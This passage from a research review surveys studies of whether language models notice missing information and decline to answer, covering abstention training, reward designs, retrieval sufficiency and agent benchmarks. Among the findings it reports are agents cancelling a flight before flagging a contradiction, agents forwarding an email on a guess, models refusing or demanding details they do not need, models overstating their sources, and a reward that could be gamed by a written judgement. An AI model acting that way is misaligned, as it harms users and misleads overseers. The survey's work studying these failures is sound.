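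Singh and colleagues doubt that such a test shows self-monitoring. In Lindsey's trials, a model that noticed only that something was odd would give the same answers as one that noticed the tampering. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone tampering with its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even after instructions on how to tell the two apart. The test could not be run on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might have done better. Singh and colleagues also argue that accurate reports would not be enough to show self-monitoring, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large could be accurate without representing anything about itself.

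Two other studies found little sign of reliable self-report. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asked eight open models to report on interventions in their own computation, and their direct reports carried no usable information. In two of the models, however, the confidence attached to a report helped predict whether it was correct, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.59. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what twelve models said about their own behaviour with an outside prediction based on how other models behave. It found no trend for more capable models to describe themselves better, whereas Lindsey had found the best introspection in the most capable Claude models.

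### Whether an outside estimate would do

A model can decline sensibly even if we don't know whether it predicts its own errors better than an outsider can. The rule for when to answer, p > L/(1 + L), uses only the chance p that the answer is right and the penalty L for a mistake, so p can come from inside the model or from a record of how it has done on similar questions.

Xiao and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on a record of eight models' right and wrong answers. For each of the eight, it predicted correctness better than a predictor trained on that model alone, with an AUROC 0.041 higher on average. A user who wants no more than 5% of accepted answers to be wrong could use it to accept answers to 30 percentage points more of the questions than by relying on Llama 3 70B's own confidence. The predictor transferred well to new models but less well to new kinds of question,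 where it needed some graded examples to restore its calibration.

People can use confidence estimates to decide when to rely on a model. Kapoor and colleagues had 181 people take a multiple-choice exam with help from a model, and showed them a confidence score beside each of its answers. People relied more on the model when a trained predictor gave a high score, and they mostly ignored random scores. The scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy.

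An outside estimate still has to be specific to the model being predicted, as Cheng's experiment with borrowed labels showed. The outside predictors that do well have learned from that model's own results, so someone has to grade its answers first and keep the grades up to date.

Even with a good record of a model's past answers, an outsider can't tell apart questions that look alike. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about the birthdays of minor botanists, gaining one point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer. The outsider would know only what share of such dates the model has stored, whereas a model with perfect self-knowledge would know which ones.

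| Dates the model has stored | Outsider's best score | Perfect insider's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 (decline every question) | 20 |
| 70 | 40 (answer every question) | 70 |
| 98 | 96 (answer every question) | 98 |

Privileged knowledge is most useful when a model knows some facts of a certain kind and not others. The disagreements in Ashuach's experiment were questions of this kind, and on them the models' own activations predicted errors only slightly better than an outsider's. For now, developers may gain more from keeping a good record of a model's errors than from asking it to introspect. Larger models could change this, since the main results come from models with 7 to 9 billion weights, though Qwen3-32B showed a similarly small advantage on two of the three factual datasets.

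Neither kind of estimate shows what is missing. A P(IK) of 18% on the rodeo question is a reason to decline, but a model could give the same low score to an ambiguous question, a misspelled name or a fact that nobody knows. To ask for the meeting minutes, a model has to notice that they are missing from the conversation, and an outsider reading the same conversation can notice that too.

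## Reasoning models that notice missing information and answer anyway

Researchers can create a context gap by deleting a premise from a problem. Suppose Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, and eats two slices. How many slices are left? The answer is 3 if the pizza had 12 slices and 8 if it had 24, but the problem doesn't give the number. Such problems make good tests because a careful reader can see what is missing. Reasoning models write out their working before they reply, so researchers can check both whether a model noticed the gap and whether it declined to answer.

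### What training on solvable problems does to abstention

In June 2025, *AbstentionBench* provided some of the first evidence that training models to reason makes them worse at declining to answer. It compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary instruction-following models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on unanswerable questions. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models get most of their training. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on complete problems but didn't make it decline more of the incomplete ones, and on one set it declined fewer. The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

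The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. Training on demonstrations and ratings improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those that lacked needed context, where abstention dropped sharply during training on demonstrations. The researchers suspect that the demonstrations include few incomplete requests. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then lowered abstention overall.

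Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied that last stage by itself. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. A right answer earned a point, but a refusal never did, because every problem was solvable. After this training, the models declined to answer at most 2% of 246 test problems that had no definite answer.

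In one example, somebody writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers began with 1, so the erased number was 7. Without that premise, 7 is still possible, but so is 37, if the numbers ran from 27 to 44. The model trained on solvable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Three of the models declined to answer 73% to 90% of the test set. The smallest declined 1%, perhaps because it wrote "I don't know" too rarely during training for that response to be reinforced. Accuracy fell by 5 points or less on most sets of complete problems, but by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems.

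The retrained models may have improved partly because they became more willing to refuse questions in general. One of them declined 99% of 1,032 factual questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens are located, but a model that refused every question would have scored 100%. The training data may have encouraged this, because another language model wrote the unsolvable versions of the problems, and about 13% of those the researchers checked were faulty. The training therefore probably rewarded some refusals of solvable problems.

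### Missing information in medical questions

*AbstentionBench* tested models on MediQ, a set of medical questions, and found that they almost never declined when they should have. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four newer models in July 2026 by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. A reply failed if it gave a confident, definite answer as though nothing were missing. For each model, judges from the other three providers assessed the replies. They failed 8% of those by Claude Opus 4.8, 21% by Grok 4.3, 30% by GPT-5.5 and 33% by Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model than the others. When GPT-5.5 judged its own replies, it failed only 14%.

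The true failure rates may be higher, because clinicians were stricter than most of the AI judges. In a sample of 50 replies, the AI judges accepted between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. The deletions were also crude, since 14 of the 33 shortened messages behind that sample could still be answered and 24 broke off mid-word, which may have alerted the models that text was missing.

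Afrasyab also removed the patient's history from 100 multiple-choice exam questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." The models had answered 92% to 96% of the complete questions correctly. Without the history, they still chose another option 10% to 20% of the time, although the instructions said that information might be insufficient. More medical knowledge would probably not have prevented these errors.

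### Measuring detection and abstention separately

A model that answers an incomplete problem may have missed the gap, or noticed it and answered anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a language model as a judge to separate the two cases. The judge decides from the reasoning whether the model noticed that information was missing, which gives the detection rate, and from the final reply whether it declined to answer, which gives the abstention rate. The judge agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time on both questions.

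Dividing the abstention rate by the detection rate gives the share of noticed gaps that led a model to decline. This works only if models never decline without noticing a gap, and people who checked 200 abstentions found no case where a model had done so.

The open and commercial models in the comparison declined 18.6% to 41.4% of incomplete problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had the lowest rate, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking declined 21.1%. Gu and colleagues then trained these two models, called DeepSeek and Qwen3 below, on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems, mostly mathematical. In plain reinforcement learning, a model earned 1 point for solving a complete problem or declining an incomplete one, lost 1 point for declining a complete one, and earned 0 otherwise.

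This raised Qwen3's abstention from 21.1% to 63.6%. The paper reports Qwen3's detection rate after training as 77.8% in the text but 69.4% in the tables, so the model still noticed the gap and answered anyway in either 14 or 6 of every 100 cases. The table below uses the 69.4% figure and groups every 100 incomplete problems by what the model did. "Prompting" means telling the untrained model to check for missing information first, and Judge-Then-Solve is Gu and colleagues' proposed method.

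| Model and method | Declined | Noticed but answered | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 18.6 | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek, prompting | 52.7 | 3.8 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek, plain reinforcement learning | 52.7 | 12.0 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5 | 0.2 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3, original | 21.1 | 31.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3, prompting | 65.8 | 7.0 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3, plain reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 5.8 | 30.6 |
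| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4 | 0.5 | 27.1 |

The original models often noticed that information was missing and answered anyway, but even more often they did not notice. A method that did nothing more than make them abstain whenever they noticed a gap would have brought DeepSeek's abstention rate to 45% and Qwen3's to 53%.

### How Judge-Then-Solve works

Judge-Then-Solve makes the model decide whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it. The model begins its reasoning by writing down the given information and what it has to find, checking whether anything necessary is missing, and concluding with "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". It goes on to solve the problem if it has judged it answerable, and otherwise must stop reasoning at once and decline. For the pizza problem, one of the paper's examples, the model writes that the total number of slices is not given and that it cannot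 answer.

Training starts with a warm-up on 1,091 demonstrations in this format. GPT-5.2 wrote them after being told whether each problem was complete. The warm-up alone made the models too cautious, and Qwen3 declined 23% of complete problems after it. Reinforcement learning then corrected most of this. For each problem, the model writes eight replies, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. The score is the sum of four terms:

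- Format: 1 if the judgement has the required form and the reasoning stops or continues as the conclusion demands, otherwise 0.
- Consistency: 1 if the reply declines after "UNANSWERABLE" or gives an answer after "ANSWERABLE", otherwise 0.
- Task: the same points as in plain reinforcement learning, but only if the reply has earned both points above.
- Length: between −0.1 and 0.1, and only for failures. Among replies that wrongly answer an incomplete problem, shorter ones score higher. Among replies that fail on a complete problem, longer ones score higher.

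Here is how the consistency and task terms score three replies to the pizza problem, assuming that all three have the right format:

| Judgement and reply | Consistency | Task | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "UNANSWERABLE", then says the number of slices is missing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "UNANSWERABLE", then answers "3 slices" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "ANSWERABLE", then assumes 12 slices and answers "3 slices" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

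A model that notices that information is missing and answers anyway gets the lowest score. It can gain two points by declining to answer, which is the intended result. It can also gain one point by writing "ANSWERABLE" and giving the same unsupported answer. That change would close the measured gap between detection and abstention without preventing any wrong answers.

DeepSeek's results show little sign of this, because its detection rose along with its abstention. Qwen3's results are less clear. Gu and colleagues trained another version of it with a warm-up and the length term but without the written judgement. That version detected 78.0% of the gaps and abstained on 69.2% of the problems, compared with 72.9% and 72.4% for Judge-Then-Solve. The written judgement therefore made Qwen3 abstain for almost every gap it detected, but it detected fewer of them, and abstention rose by only 3 points.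 Gu and colleagues ran each kind of training once, so a difference that small could be chance.

### The effect on complete problems

Judge-Then-Solve also made the models decline some problems they could have solved. DeepSeek's answer rate on complete problems fell from 100% to 92.4%, and Qwen3's from 100% to 94.7%. The share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3. These shares seem to cover only the problems a model answered, since Qwen3 with only the warm-up answered 76.8% of problems but scored 89.0%. If so, the share of all complete problems solved fell further, to about 80% for DeepSeek and 88% for Qwen3.

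Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the users' questions are incomplete. Compared with prompting, Judge-Then-Solve gives Qwen3 about 7 more proper refusals per 100 incomplete problems and about 4 fewer right answers per 100 complete ones. If a proper refusal is worth as much as a right answer, the training helps Qwen3 overall only when more than about 40% of the questions are incomplete, and DeepSeek only when more than about 19% are. In medicine, where an invented fact can do more harm than a needless refusal, the training would be worthwhile at lower percentages. It also saves computation. On complete problems, DeepSeek wrote about half as much as before and Qwen3 less than a third as much, and on incomplete ones both wrote about an eighth as much.

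### Rewards for naming what is missing

The person who asked about the pizza needs to know that the number of slices is missing, and a bare refusal doesn't tell them. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for naming the missing item. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and a correct explanation of what is missing earns another 0.7. A small verifier model compares the explanation with a reference. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" loses 1. Correct format earns a further point on both kinds of question.

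Before training, Qwen2.5 3B declined 9.4% of the unanswerable questions in the test and almost never named the missing information. After training, it declined 68.1%, and on 55.1% it both declined and correctly named what was missing. DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger and had no special training for this, declined 52.2% and did both on 46.5%. It needlessly declined only 8.5% of answerable questions, compared with 20.4% for the trained Qwen model.

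The reward for naming the gap contributed less than the demonstrations did. Without the reward, the model still named the gap correctly on 50.2% of the questions, because it had already trained on demonstrations that did so. When Liang and colleagues kept the reward but left out the demonstrations, the model declined to answer 65.1% of the questions but named the gap correctly on only 8.5%.

Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, but the training included mathematics practice, which offset a loss from learning to decline. A version trained without any unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, about 10 points higher. The loss would have been larger without the penalty for needless refusals. When that penalty was removed, the model declined 36.2% of the answerable questions.

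In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and prefer some useful replies to others. Besides refusing, a model can ask for the missing number or give an answer that depends on it, such as "If the pizza had n slices, 5n/12 − 2 are left." The table shows what each reply would earn under three of these schemes, excluding points for format.

| Reply to the pizza problem | Shi and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Tong and colleagues |
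|---|---|---|---|
| "3 slices" | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| "3 slices, assuming the pizza had 12" | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know. The number of slices is missing" | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| "5n/12 − 2, where n is the number of slices" | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "How many slices did the pizza have?" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gu's training judge also counts a formula with variables as an answer, so Judge-Then-Solve would discourage the reply "5n/12 − 2" even though it is correct and useful.

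Tong and colleagues found that refusals appeared early in training, while questions and conditional answers became more common only gradually. Kang's account of "I don't know" as a blind guess would predict this order. On their test of missing premises, Qwen3-8B scored 22.8 after a warm-up, 8.7 after reinforcement learning on solvable problems alone, 48.7 after training to say "I don't know", and 51.7 with the graded rewards. The last difference is small, and the test ranked replies in the same way as the graded rewards, which favours the model trained on them. Nobody answered the model's questions, so the experiments don't show whether asking led to better final answers. This limitation matters most for agents, which may need a missing detail before they can act.

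### Stopping once the gap is found

Reasoning models often write long responses to problems they can't solve. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compare them with people. The 83 participants included in the analysis spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and recognised the unanswerable ones at a rate well above chance. The models' reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably longer, even though they had usually mentioned the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning.

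The researchers designed a reward that penalises whatever a model writes after that point:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model notices in sentence 10 that the number of slices is missing. If it stops after sentence 12 and declines to answer, it scores 0.92. If it keeps reasoning until sentence 40, it scores 0.63 for declining and 0.13 for answering "3 slices". A model could also raise its score by delaying any mention of the gap, but in practice the models mostly shortened the reasoning after that mention.

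The researchers trained four small models with this reward and, for comparison, with two other rewards, one based only on correctness and one that added a penalty for length of any kind.

| Reward | Average reasoning on unanswerable questions, in tokens | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,261 | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | −2 points |
| Correctness and a general length penalty | 243 | −9 points |
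| Correctness and a penalty after the gap is noticed | 591 | −3 points |

Abstention improved under all three rewards. The average gain is 14.7% in the paper's abstract and 17.5 percentage points in its results section. Rewarding correctness alone improved abstention with almost no change in reasoning length, so shorter reasoning can't have caused most of the improvement. The training data probably mattered more, since about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. The new reward's added benefit was much shorter reasoning without the loss of accuracy that a general length penalty caused.

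Gu's experiments give more direct support for an effect of length. Adding the length term to Judge-Then-Solve raised abstention from 79.7% to 88.5% for DeepSeek and from 67.7% to 72.4% for Qwen3. Detection also rose for both models, which is unexpected if the term only keeps a model from dismissing a gap it has already noticed.

### Recognition or a learned format

A model could write "UNANSWERABLE" because it has worked out that the number of slices is missing, or because the problem resembles those paired with that word in its training. Judge-Then-Solve models decline after nearly every gap they report, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, since the demonstrations and rewards taught them to follow that word with a refusal. Qwen3's refusal rates are more informative. It declined 72% of incomplete problems and only 5% of complete ones, so its judgement must depend on some difference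 between them, though that difference may be superficial. Some of the incomplete test problems came from *AbstentionBench*, which made them by deleting everything before the final question, and a model could learn to spot such an abrupt opening.

Gu and colleagues measured the model's average uncertainty per token on problems with a missing premise. It rose from 0.36 before Judge-Then-Solve training to 0.63 after, consistent with the expectation that the training would make Qwen3 or DeepSeek less sure of its next word on such problems. But there are many more ways to word a refusal than to write the next line of a calculation, so a model that declines will seem less certain whether or not it understands the problem.

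Better evidence comes from models that had no such training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, interrupted five reasoning models while they worked on unsolvable mathematics problems. In more than half the cases where a model ran out of space without reaching a conclusion, interrupting it earlier would have produced a correct refusal. When told that a problem was unanswerable and asked why, the models could often explain correctly. This shows that they could find the gap when asked to look for one, but not that they had already found it.

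Liu and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Most were over 80% accurate by the end of the reasoning. Using such a probe to decide when to encourage a refusal raised Qwen3-14B's abstention from 54% to 78% and lowered its accuracy on solvable problems by less than 2 points. The models therefore held usable information about the gap before anyone taught them a format for reporting it. As with the probes for factual questions, it would help to compare these results with those of a probe on another model's activations, or a classifier that saw only the problem's wording. If either did as well, the signal might reflect how the researchers had altered the problems.

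A more demanding test would leave the same information missing but vary whether the question requires it. Jenny's problem doesn't give the number of slices, but a model can still work out what fraction of the pizza she gave away (7/12). A model that reacts to incomplete-looking text would decline both this question and the original, while one that recognises what each answer requires would decline only the original. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) applies this idea to medicine, using incomplete cases in which the available facts are sometimes enough to settle the decision and sometimes not. The models sometimes declined needlessly, but more often decided too early. In 102 of the 125 errors that the researchers classified, the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item. Judge-Then-Solve models could be tested on such cases without retraining.

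Researchers could also supply the missing item and see whether the model's judgement changes. It should change if the model is told that the pizza had 24 slices, but not if it is told that the pizza cost £9. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) made a similar comparison using 200 patient descriptions, for which a model could give a diagnosis, ask for more information or leave the decision to a clinician. For the Qwen model, it compared information chosen for its relevance with information chosen at random. The relevant information clearly affected whether the model gave a diagnosis, but had a less clear effect on whether the diagnosis was right. A model can therefore become more willing to answer without becoming better able to answer correctly, and a test that looked only at its judgement would miss this.

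Training a model on unanswerable problems is evidently not enough to teach it to recognise kinds of gaps it wasn't trained on. Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on equal numbers of incomplete problems from three sources. It scored 51.7 on their test after training on problems made by their own method, and 47.4 after training on Shi's problems. After training on problems made by cutting a single link in a chain of calculations, it scored only 15.4, not much above the 8.7 it scored after training on solvable problems alone.

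## Gaps in supplied documents and in instructions to agents

People often attach a document that doesn't contain the answer they want, or leave a detail out of an instruction to an agent, a model that can take actions such as sending emails or booking flights. Both are more common than giving a model a pizza problem with the number of slices removed. In both cases, the missing information is in another file or known to the user, and the model may be able to get it.

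### When a document contains enough to answer

Many assistants search a collection of documents and put the passages they find into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A passage can be closely related to a question without answering it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that 404 errors come from mistyped addresses and moved pages is relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

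*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient context for a question if the information in it supports a plausible answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The text doesn't have to be true, so a passage that gives the wrong birthday for a botanist would still be sufficient for a question about that birthday. A system can therefore check for sufficiency without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

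The models Joren and colleagues tested, all from 2024, declined fewer questions once they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is appropriate, since some of the documents contained the answer. The harm is clearer in Gemma, a smaller Google model, which gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The researchers suggest that any supplied text may raise a model's confidence, much as a familiar name can.

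The models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from training, some were guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others combined part of a passage with information from training. A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose all of these answers. Joren and colleagues instead used the sufficiency label and the model's confidence together to predict errors, and had the system decline when the predicted risk was too high. On most of their tests, this gave more accurate answers than confidence alone at the same number of questions answered.

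Irrelevant passages can also make models too cautious. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* found that when every passage was irrelevant, small open models often declined questions they could otherwise answer. In the paper's example, a model that can give the end date of the 2022 Winter Olympics answers "I don't know" after reading about a bobsleigh event at those Games.

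Newer models seldom decline to answer when a text lacks one item they need. *Load-Bearing Context* tested three of them on 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers translate an unfamiliar language using only the examples provided. The experimenters deleted the example in each puzzle whose loss would affect the most questions. In a puzzle about Pali, they deleted the only example containing *hoti* ("is"), a word needed to answer two questions. The instructions told the models to write "N/A" if they couldn't answer from the examples. The deletions led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to abstain on eleven puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash on two and GPT-5.4 on none. Sonnet abstained almost as often after random deletions, so its abstentions depended little on whether the missing example mattered.

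In a separate test, Gemini received the original puzzle and its answers, and had to judge whether the shortened version could still be solved. It correctly rejected 33 of the 46 puzzles that had lost a needed word. Having the original made this much easier, so the result doesn't show that Gemini had detected the gaps while solving. The models still gave many right answers after the deletions, perhaps because they had memorized the published puzzles or could infer the missing word, so answering was sometimes reasonable.

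### Questions that the material only partly covers

A student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score is needed and whether a 70% average is enough. The assistant's reference material covers the degree and the test score but not the average. The material is insufficient under the definition of sufficient context, but a good reply would still answer the first two questions and say that the material doesn't cover the third.

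Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scored each part of such questions separately. The pilot had five scenarios, each with six versions of the material that covered different parts of the question. A judge model gave every part one of six verdicts. Suppose the admissions material says that most programmes require an English score of 6.5 and doesn't mention averages:

| Verdict | Example |
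|---|---|
| Correct answer | "Most programmes require 6.5" |
| Answer plus an unsupported claim | "You need 6.5" |
| Correct withholding | "The material doesn't say whether 70% is enough" |
| Unsupported claim | "An average of 70% is normally enough" |
| Unnecessary withholding | "I can't tell you what English score you need" |
| Refusal | The model declines on grounds of safety or policy |

A claim counted as unsupported even if it was true or hedged. With no instruction about how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something. The rates fell to 0% and 6%, although Llama also began to withhold 7% of the answers the material contained. The models could therefore usually tell which parts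 the material covered, but did not act on this until told to.

After that instruction, the main remaining failure was overstating the material. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "No", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". A reader who hasn't seen the material can't detect the overstatement, because the rest of the answer is correct.

The measured failure rate depended on the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, the failure appeared in 2% of Haiku's covered parts and 8% of Llama's. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, judging the same replies, the rates were 17% and 19%. Without extra instruction, Haiku handled more parts correctly than Llama when Haiku was the judge (54% against 44%), but the two models were too close to separate when Sonnet was the judge (30% and 32%).

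Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the verdicts and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. Most of the disagreements were about whether an answer added a claim. With 30 cases and one human labeller, the pilot is too small to establish how often models strengthen what they read. But it suggests a risk for training, because a developer who used a lenient judge to reward careful answers would also reward added claims.

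### Listing what might be missing, then checking

A model that says "insufficient" may be right for the wrong reason. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, therefore ask a model to name the missing item:

1. Llama 3.1 8B reads the question and the text five times and says each time what information is missing, if any.
2. A program compares the meanings of the five replies and picks the one most similar to the others.
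3. GPT-4o looks for the named item in the text. If it finds the item, the text counts as sufficient, and otherwise as insufficient.

The method asks the model five times because single replies are unreliable. When asked whether an article showed how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour, the model found the figure in one reply, but in another said that the article gave only the band's total earnings. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of the prompt from Joren and colleagues, which asks directly whether the text is sufficient.

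| Test | Direct question | List, then check | List, then check strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 84.0% | 85.2% | – |
| Questions about BBC news | 63.9% | 78.8% | – |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9% | 69.5% | 84.1% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 57.6% | 90.2% |

The method did best on open-ended questions and worst on the two tests that demand a literal answer. One FaithEval question asks what teachers are at high risk for. The passage lists stress among the hazards of teaching, but the test's designers had removed a sentence about burnout, so they counted the passage as insufficient. GPT-4o accepted stress as the answer, as many readers would. Telling it to reject inferences raised the score from 57.6% to 90.2%. However, all the FaithEval passages in this experiment lacked the needed information, so a stricter check could only raise the score. Jain and Garimella report results with the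 stricter check for only those two tests.

The check can confirm that an item is absent even if the question doesn't require it. If the model listed Ali's street address as missing, the GPT-4o check would confirm its absence and wrongly classify the text as insufficient for naming the country. But a correct list of missing items gives the system something to search for or ask about, unlike a yes-or-no verdict.

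### Combining the passages with what the model knows

If the passages don't give the botanist's birthday but the model has stored it, nothing is missing. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, build this into training by sorting questions into four quadrants. They find out what a model knows by sampling its answers without any passages, as Cheng and colleagues did, and GPT-4o judges whether the passages contain the answer. Each quadrant has its own preferred and rejected replies:

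| | The model knows the date | The model doesn't know the date |
|---|---|---|
| **The passages give it** | Prefer the date to "I don't know" | Prefer the date to a wrong date or "I don't know" |
| **The passages don't give it** | Prefer the date to a wrong date or "I don't know" | Prefer "I don't know" to any date, even the right one |

The last cell contains an unusually direct signal about gaps. A program that compares replies with an answer key would reward the right date there, but Sun and colleagues rank it below an admission that the model doesn't know, because the model had no basis for the date and they don't want to encourage lucky guesses.

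They trained on 10,000 such preferences, starting with models that other researchers had taught to answer despite unhelpful passages. Before this training, the Llama 2 7B version declined none of the questions it should have declined. Afterward, it declined 65% of them, and the share of all questions it handled properly rose from 46.2% to 64.1%. But the share it answered correctly among questions that the passages or its memory could settle fell from 70.2% to 63.7%. About 38% of its admissions of ignorance were on these answerable questions, so it had become too cautious about some of them.

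The bottom-left cell conflicts with the admissions pilot, where an answer from memory counts as an unsupported claim even if it is true. Both rules suit their settings, because a botanist's birthday doesn't change but an entry requirement may have changed since the model was trained. So a model has to know which sources the user will accept, as well as which facts it has.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

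Instructions can leave out what the user wants as well as the facts needed to do it. For example, the developer of a travel assistant may forget to tell it to remind people about visas. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined 60 plausible requirements for giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. They included some requirements in each prompt, left out others, and checked how often the replies met each one.

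In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This figure measures how often models reliably guessed what a developer wanted, so higher is better. It doesn't show how often they made wrong assumptions or whether they disclosed them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) miscites it as the rate at which models assume values for omitted facts without saying so and then answer.

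Models reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, the kind they guessed best, but only 22.9% of those that apply only in some circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. Updating a model could also change its guesses without notice. Yang and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. Models followed each written requirement less reliably as the list grew, so writing everything down did not fully solve the problem.

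A model can reasonably guess that readers want a summary at the top, and asking about every such preference would be tiresome, but it can't guess the date of an eviction notice. Lou and Shin focus on people who go to court without a lawyer, who often leave out important facts because they don't know which ones matter. The model has to ask for those facts, since such a person can't be expected to notice that they are missing.

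### Agents that should stop, and agents that stop too often

An agent that guesses can do damage that a later correction won't undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces with tools for email, files, payments and travel. One task in each pair was complete, and the agent should have carried it out. The other differed by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the stored data, so the agent should have refused or asked a question. An agent passed a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero, and one that chose at random would average at most 25%.

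For tasks that changed something, the researchers checked the record of the agent's actions as well as its final message, which caught cases where the two did not match. Seven models were told to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions. They cancelled it before pointing out the contradiction, leaving the traveller with no flight.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs, 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but held back on only 59.1% of those they should not have. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier. Stronger ones have appeared since, but they may not have closed this gap, because the tested models that were better at completing tasks were not generally better at stopping.

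The experimenters removed the sender from one instruction, leaving "Find the email from about Noah Patel's birth details". Several emails could have matched. Gemini 3 Flash picked one, forwarded it and saved a record to a chart without asking who had sent it, although the omission was obvious. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake on a task with no missing information. It had the order number it needed, but asked for the customer's account number before it would proceed.

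An instruction that corrects one of these faults can worsen the other. Liu and colleagues added a paragraph telling agents to check each request, never to guess missing details, and to refuse or ask if anything was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 40.1% to 62.9%, higher than any model had scored without the paragraph. Opus 4.7's score fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it completed only 56% of the tasks it should have carried out, down from 76%. The researchers knew what the test contained when they wrote the paragraph, so an ordinary developer might gain less.

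Some problems became apparent only while the agent was working, for example when a file turned out to be confidential. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, a tool had already returned the relevant information and the agent went ahead anyway. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail to act on what they know. That may credit the agents with too much knowledge, since information can appear in an agent's record without the agent recognizing that it matters.

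They also describe a parallel study by Luo, Wen and Wang, which adapted existing tests of shopping, computer administration and question answering so that some tasks became impossible. For instance, an agent might have to buy an item that the shop doesn't stock. That study measured both whether agents stopped and how quickly, since an agent that gives up only after fifty useless searches has wasted time and money.

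### Choosing between asking, assuming, looking up and stopping

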